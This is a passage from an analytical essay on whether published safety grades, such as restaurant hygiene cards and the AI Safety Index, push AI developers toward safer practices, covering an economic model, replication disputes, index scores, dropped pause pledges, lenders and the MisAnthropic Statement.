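Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b reflects how much unsafe output costs the client. The provider's amount of safety data is n, and the client's is k. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, reflects how well the provider's general data suits the client's task, and β is how quickly accidents fall as data grows. If β is 1, doubling the amount in brackets halves the cost of unsafe output.

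The provider invests in safety because a safer model saves its clients money, and it can bargain for part of that saving through a higher fee. With a subscription fee and half the bargaining power, it gets half the saving, so it invests less than would maximize the industry's total profit. If ρ is 0.5 and clients still add data of their own, the provider collects only a quarter of the profit-maximizing amount of safety data. The clients would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but each one negotiates its own fee.

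Competition pushes clients the other way. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and takes business from its rivals, so it gains more than the industry does. With five clients selling moderately similar products (a similarity of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β at 1, each client aims for about 53% more safety data than would maximize industry profit. But competition also shrinks the profits that make safety worth investing in. Going from two clients to ten cuts each client's target by a third. The provider can make up for this because its safety training benefits all the clients, and with enough clients it does all the safety training itself.

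In the model, clients know how safe the product is, but real clients often don't. A trustworthy grade could help them bargain for a safer product. This is a decent argument for grading harms that clients bear. It applies to harms to strangers only if the client is penalized or its reputation suffers as a result.

Tsoy studies smaller errors, such as toxic replies, which become steadily rarer as safety data grows, and leaves out catastrophes. Catastrophes are too rare to fit this pattern, and one could bankrupt the client as well as the provider. The main model also has only one provider, so it can't show whether competition between AI developers makes them more careful or less.

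### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

The best-known evidence that a published grade can reduce harm comes from restaurants. In January 1998, two months after a local television station aired hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards for restaurant windows. Inspectors had visited the restaurants for years, but the cards let diners see the results at the door.

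*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue didn't depend on its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Scores might have risen because inspectors became more generous, so Jin and Leslie also checked hospital records and found that the cards cut admissions for food-related illness by 20%.

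This result became very influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the policy debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019). Ho and colleagues reproduced the result, but after extending the hospital data from five years to 26, they concluded that it didn't hold up.

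A few years before Los Angeles introduced the cards, the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history hit the south of the state. As the outbreak faded, food-related admissions fell by about 17% both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, where no county had changed its grading. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to those other counties, they found the same apparent effect of the cards.

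They also found a flaw in the original calculation, which compared food-related illnesses with other digestive illnesses and assumed that both followed the same trend outside Los Angeles. The two trends moved in opposite directions there. Correcting this, with Southern California as the comparison, turned an apparent 24% fall into a 2% rise, which is indistinguishable from zero.

Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that illness still fell in Los Angeles compared with central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California wasn't significant, and suggested that the cards might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found no significant ones, but they acknowledged that the better study designs can't reliably detect even a substantial effect. The cards may have prevented some illness, but the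 hospital data are poor evidence that they did.

Ho and colleagues didn't re-examine the effects on inspection scores and revenue. Later work also suggests that diners respond to grades. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that showing San Francisco's hygiene scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to others. A prominent warning cut intentions by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to get a second warning.

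Restaurants are an unusually favorable case for published grades, because the person who reads the grade is also the person who might get sick. Jin and Leslie (2009), in *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene*, found that reputation is a stronger incentive for restaurants when more of their customers return. Someone whose records leak in an AI-assisted attack may never have been the developer's customer.

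### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The AI Safety Index has now graded some developers four times. These are the overall scores, on a scale where an A+ is worth 4.3:

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
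| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 |

The top three score higher than in 2024, but most of that rise came early, and the panel and indicators changed during that time. From summer 2025 to summer 2026, Anthropic gained 0.02 points and xAI lost almost half its score. The average for the seven companies in both editions rose only slightly, from 1.40 to 1.47. Over the last six months of that period, scores fell for seven of the eight companies then in the index and rose only for Meta.

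Small changes in score mean very little. If the institute replaced one of its seven reviewers with someone a full grade point stricter in every domain, most companies' scores would fall by about 0.14, nearly as much as the average fall of 0.16 since winter. OpenAI dropped from a C+ to a C by losing 0.03 points.

The latest edition also added two indicators to the current harms domain, one on safety incidents and one on military use. They probably don't explain xAI's decline, since the company already had an F in that domain in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). Its grades fell in four of the other five domains. Anthropic's total was steady, but its grade fell from a B to a C+ for risk assessment and slipped for information sharing, while its grades in the other four domains improved.

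No developer appears to have publicly credited a safety improvement to its grade. The closest thing to a documented effect comes from the institute itself. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, reported that five companies had answered the index's survey for the first time, and called this a win for transparency. Answering it is one of the index's indicators, so this is good evidence that companies will complete a survey to improve their grade, but not that they will make their models safer.

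Meta's progress is the best candidate for a real improvement. The Future of Life Institute credits the company with a more detailed safety framework and with rewards for people who report flaws that could contribute to a catastrophe. But the Institute notes that five companies, including Meta, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. The law may therefore explain most of Meta's progress.

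In each edition, the institute recommends changes to each company. In the latest, for example, it recommends that OpenAI stop its leaders from overriding its internal safety advisers. To test its influence, the institute could publish a random half of its recommendations and keep the rest private for a year. If companies adopted the published half more often, publicity would be the likely reason. The test would delay some useful advice, so the institute should still publish anything urgent.

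### The retreat from pledges to pause

The clearest change in developers' policies during this period weakened them. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause on its own if its models became too dangerous. According to The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026), its revised policy has two columns, one for what the company refuses to do by itself and one for what it thinks the whole industry should avoid.

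The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Some companies made their pledges depend on what competitors do. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have a lasting replacement.

Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B- over the same months, even though it gave up its pause commitment, one of its most expensive promises. The institute urges it to restore that commitment, but credits it with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits. Those are reasonable grounds for a good grade, and the change in the panel may also have helped.

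It is hard to get a developer to pause through publicity because a pause costs so much. GlobalCapital's *Rating agencies vs AI* puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $65 billion in July 2026, up from $9 billion at the end of 2025, or about $8 billion more each month. If a three-month pause delayed that growth by three months, annualized revenue would be about $24 billion lower than without the pause. The loss might be smaller, since the company could keep selling its existing models, but a better grade would be very unlikely to make up for it.

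Developers have a fair argument for making pauses conditional, since a careful company that stops alone may lose customers to a less careful one. The Future of Life Institute objects that the companies' new proposals set demanding conditions. Several well-funded developers in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time under terms that others could verify. None of the companies has promised to stop first, and the proposals don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide.

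### What lenders look at

Lenders have more power over AI developers than most readers of a scorecard do, because developers need huge amounts of money. But lenders seem to give safety little weight when they judge AI companies. When SpaceX, which now includes xAI, sold $20 billion of bonds in the summer of 2026, Moody's, S&P and Fitch all gave it investment-grade ratings. A few weeks later, xAI got an F in the AI Safety Index. The two grades are compatible because credit ratings measure the ability to repay debt, and SpaceX had $94 billion in cash to cover $66 billion in liabilities.

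GlobalCapital's discussion of AI companies' credit is about cash flow, debt and cheaper Chinese competitors. It also raises the question of how rating agencies will apply their environmental and social standards, but the problems it mentions are fossil fuels and lost jobs. This is unsurprising, because credit ratings measure only the risk to lenders.

Even perfectly informed lenders would add little pressure. Suppose they have lent the hypothetical developer $20 billion and would lose all of it in the $1 trillion accident. Cutting the yearly chance of the accident from 0.2% to 0.1% would save them $20 million a year on average, so they could accept that much less interest. That is only 7% of the cost of the safety measure, and it is already counted in the $200 million saving in liability.

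### First place in a weak field

A published grade can also do harm if people treat the best of several poor grades as an endorsement. Anthropic's C+ is the highest in the index, and on that basis Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, called it "the safest AI company in the world". The article then criticizes the company, but an advertiser could use the phrase alone. Being first also gives Anthropic little reason to improve, because its score could fall by 0.38 points before OpenAI caught up.

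On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a broad coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its safety image to attract investors, employees and the public. It also says the company has weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for rules that serve its own interests. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement, accuses Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

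The signatories include Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre, the chair and the chief executive of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, one of the seven reviewers for the latest index. Their position is consistent, because a developer can be more careful than its competitors and still be unsafe. But an institute that campaigns on AI risk may find it harder to convince skeptics that its grades are neutral. On one of its indicators, companies get credit for endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organized.

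Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a reply to the statement. In September, it answered the researcher who had resigned by saying it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", City AM reported. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down or add safeguards. Its claim may well be true, and the index broadly supports it. But the claim only compares Anthropic with its competitors, while the critics say the whole race is too dangerous.

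The statement didn't stop the share sale. *AISN #86* reports that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest listing ever (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This is weak evidence that investors ignore safety, because the statement came only a day earlier and nobody knows what the shares would have sold for without it. Some investors may also have paid more because they thought Anthropic was careful.

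If the company's reputation for safety raised its valuation by 1%, the added $15 billion would cover the $300 million annual cost of the measure for 50 years. Reputation could therefore be a strong incentive if investors rewarded reductions in risk. If they reward the safety label instead, the company can spend the $15 billion on building more capable models. Whether that makes outsiders safer depends on whether the money would otherwise have gone to a more careless developer or to something other than AI.

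A rater can make a misleading endorsement less likely by publishing a minimum standard alongside the ranking. It could list the safeguards a developer needs before anyone should call it safe, and say so when no company has them all. eWeek came close to this with its headline that no major AI lab had scored above a C+, which gives readers a much better idea of the field than the name of the winner.
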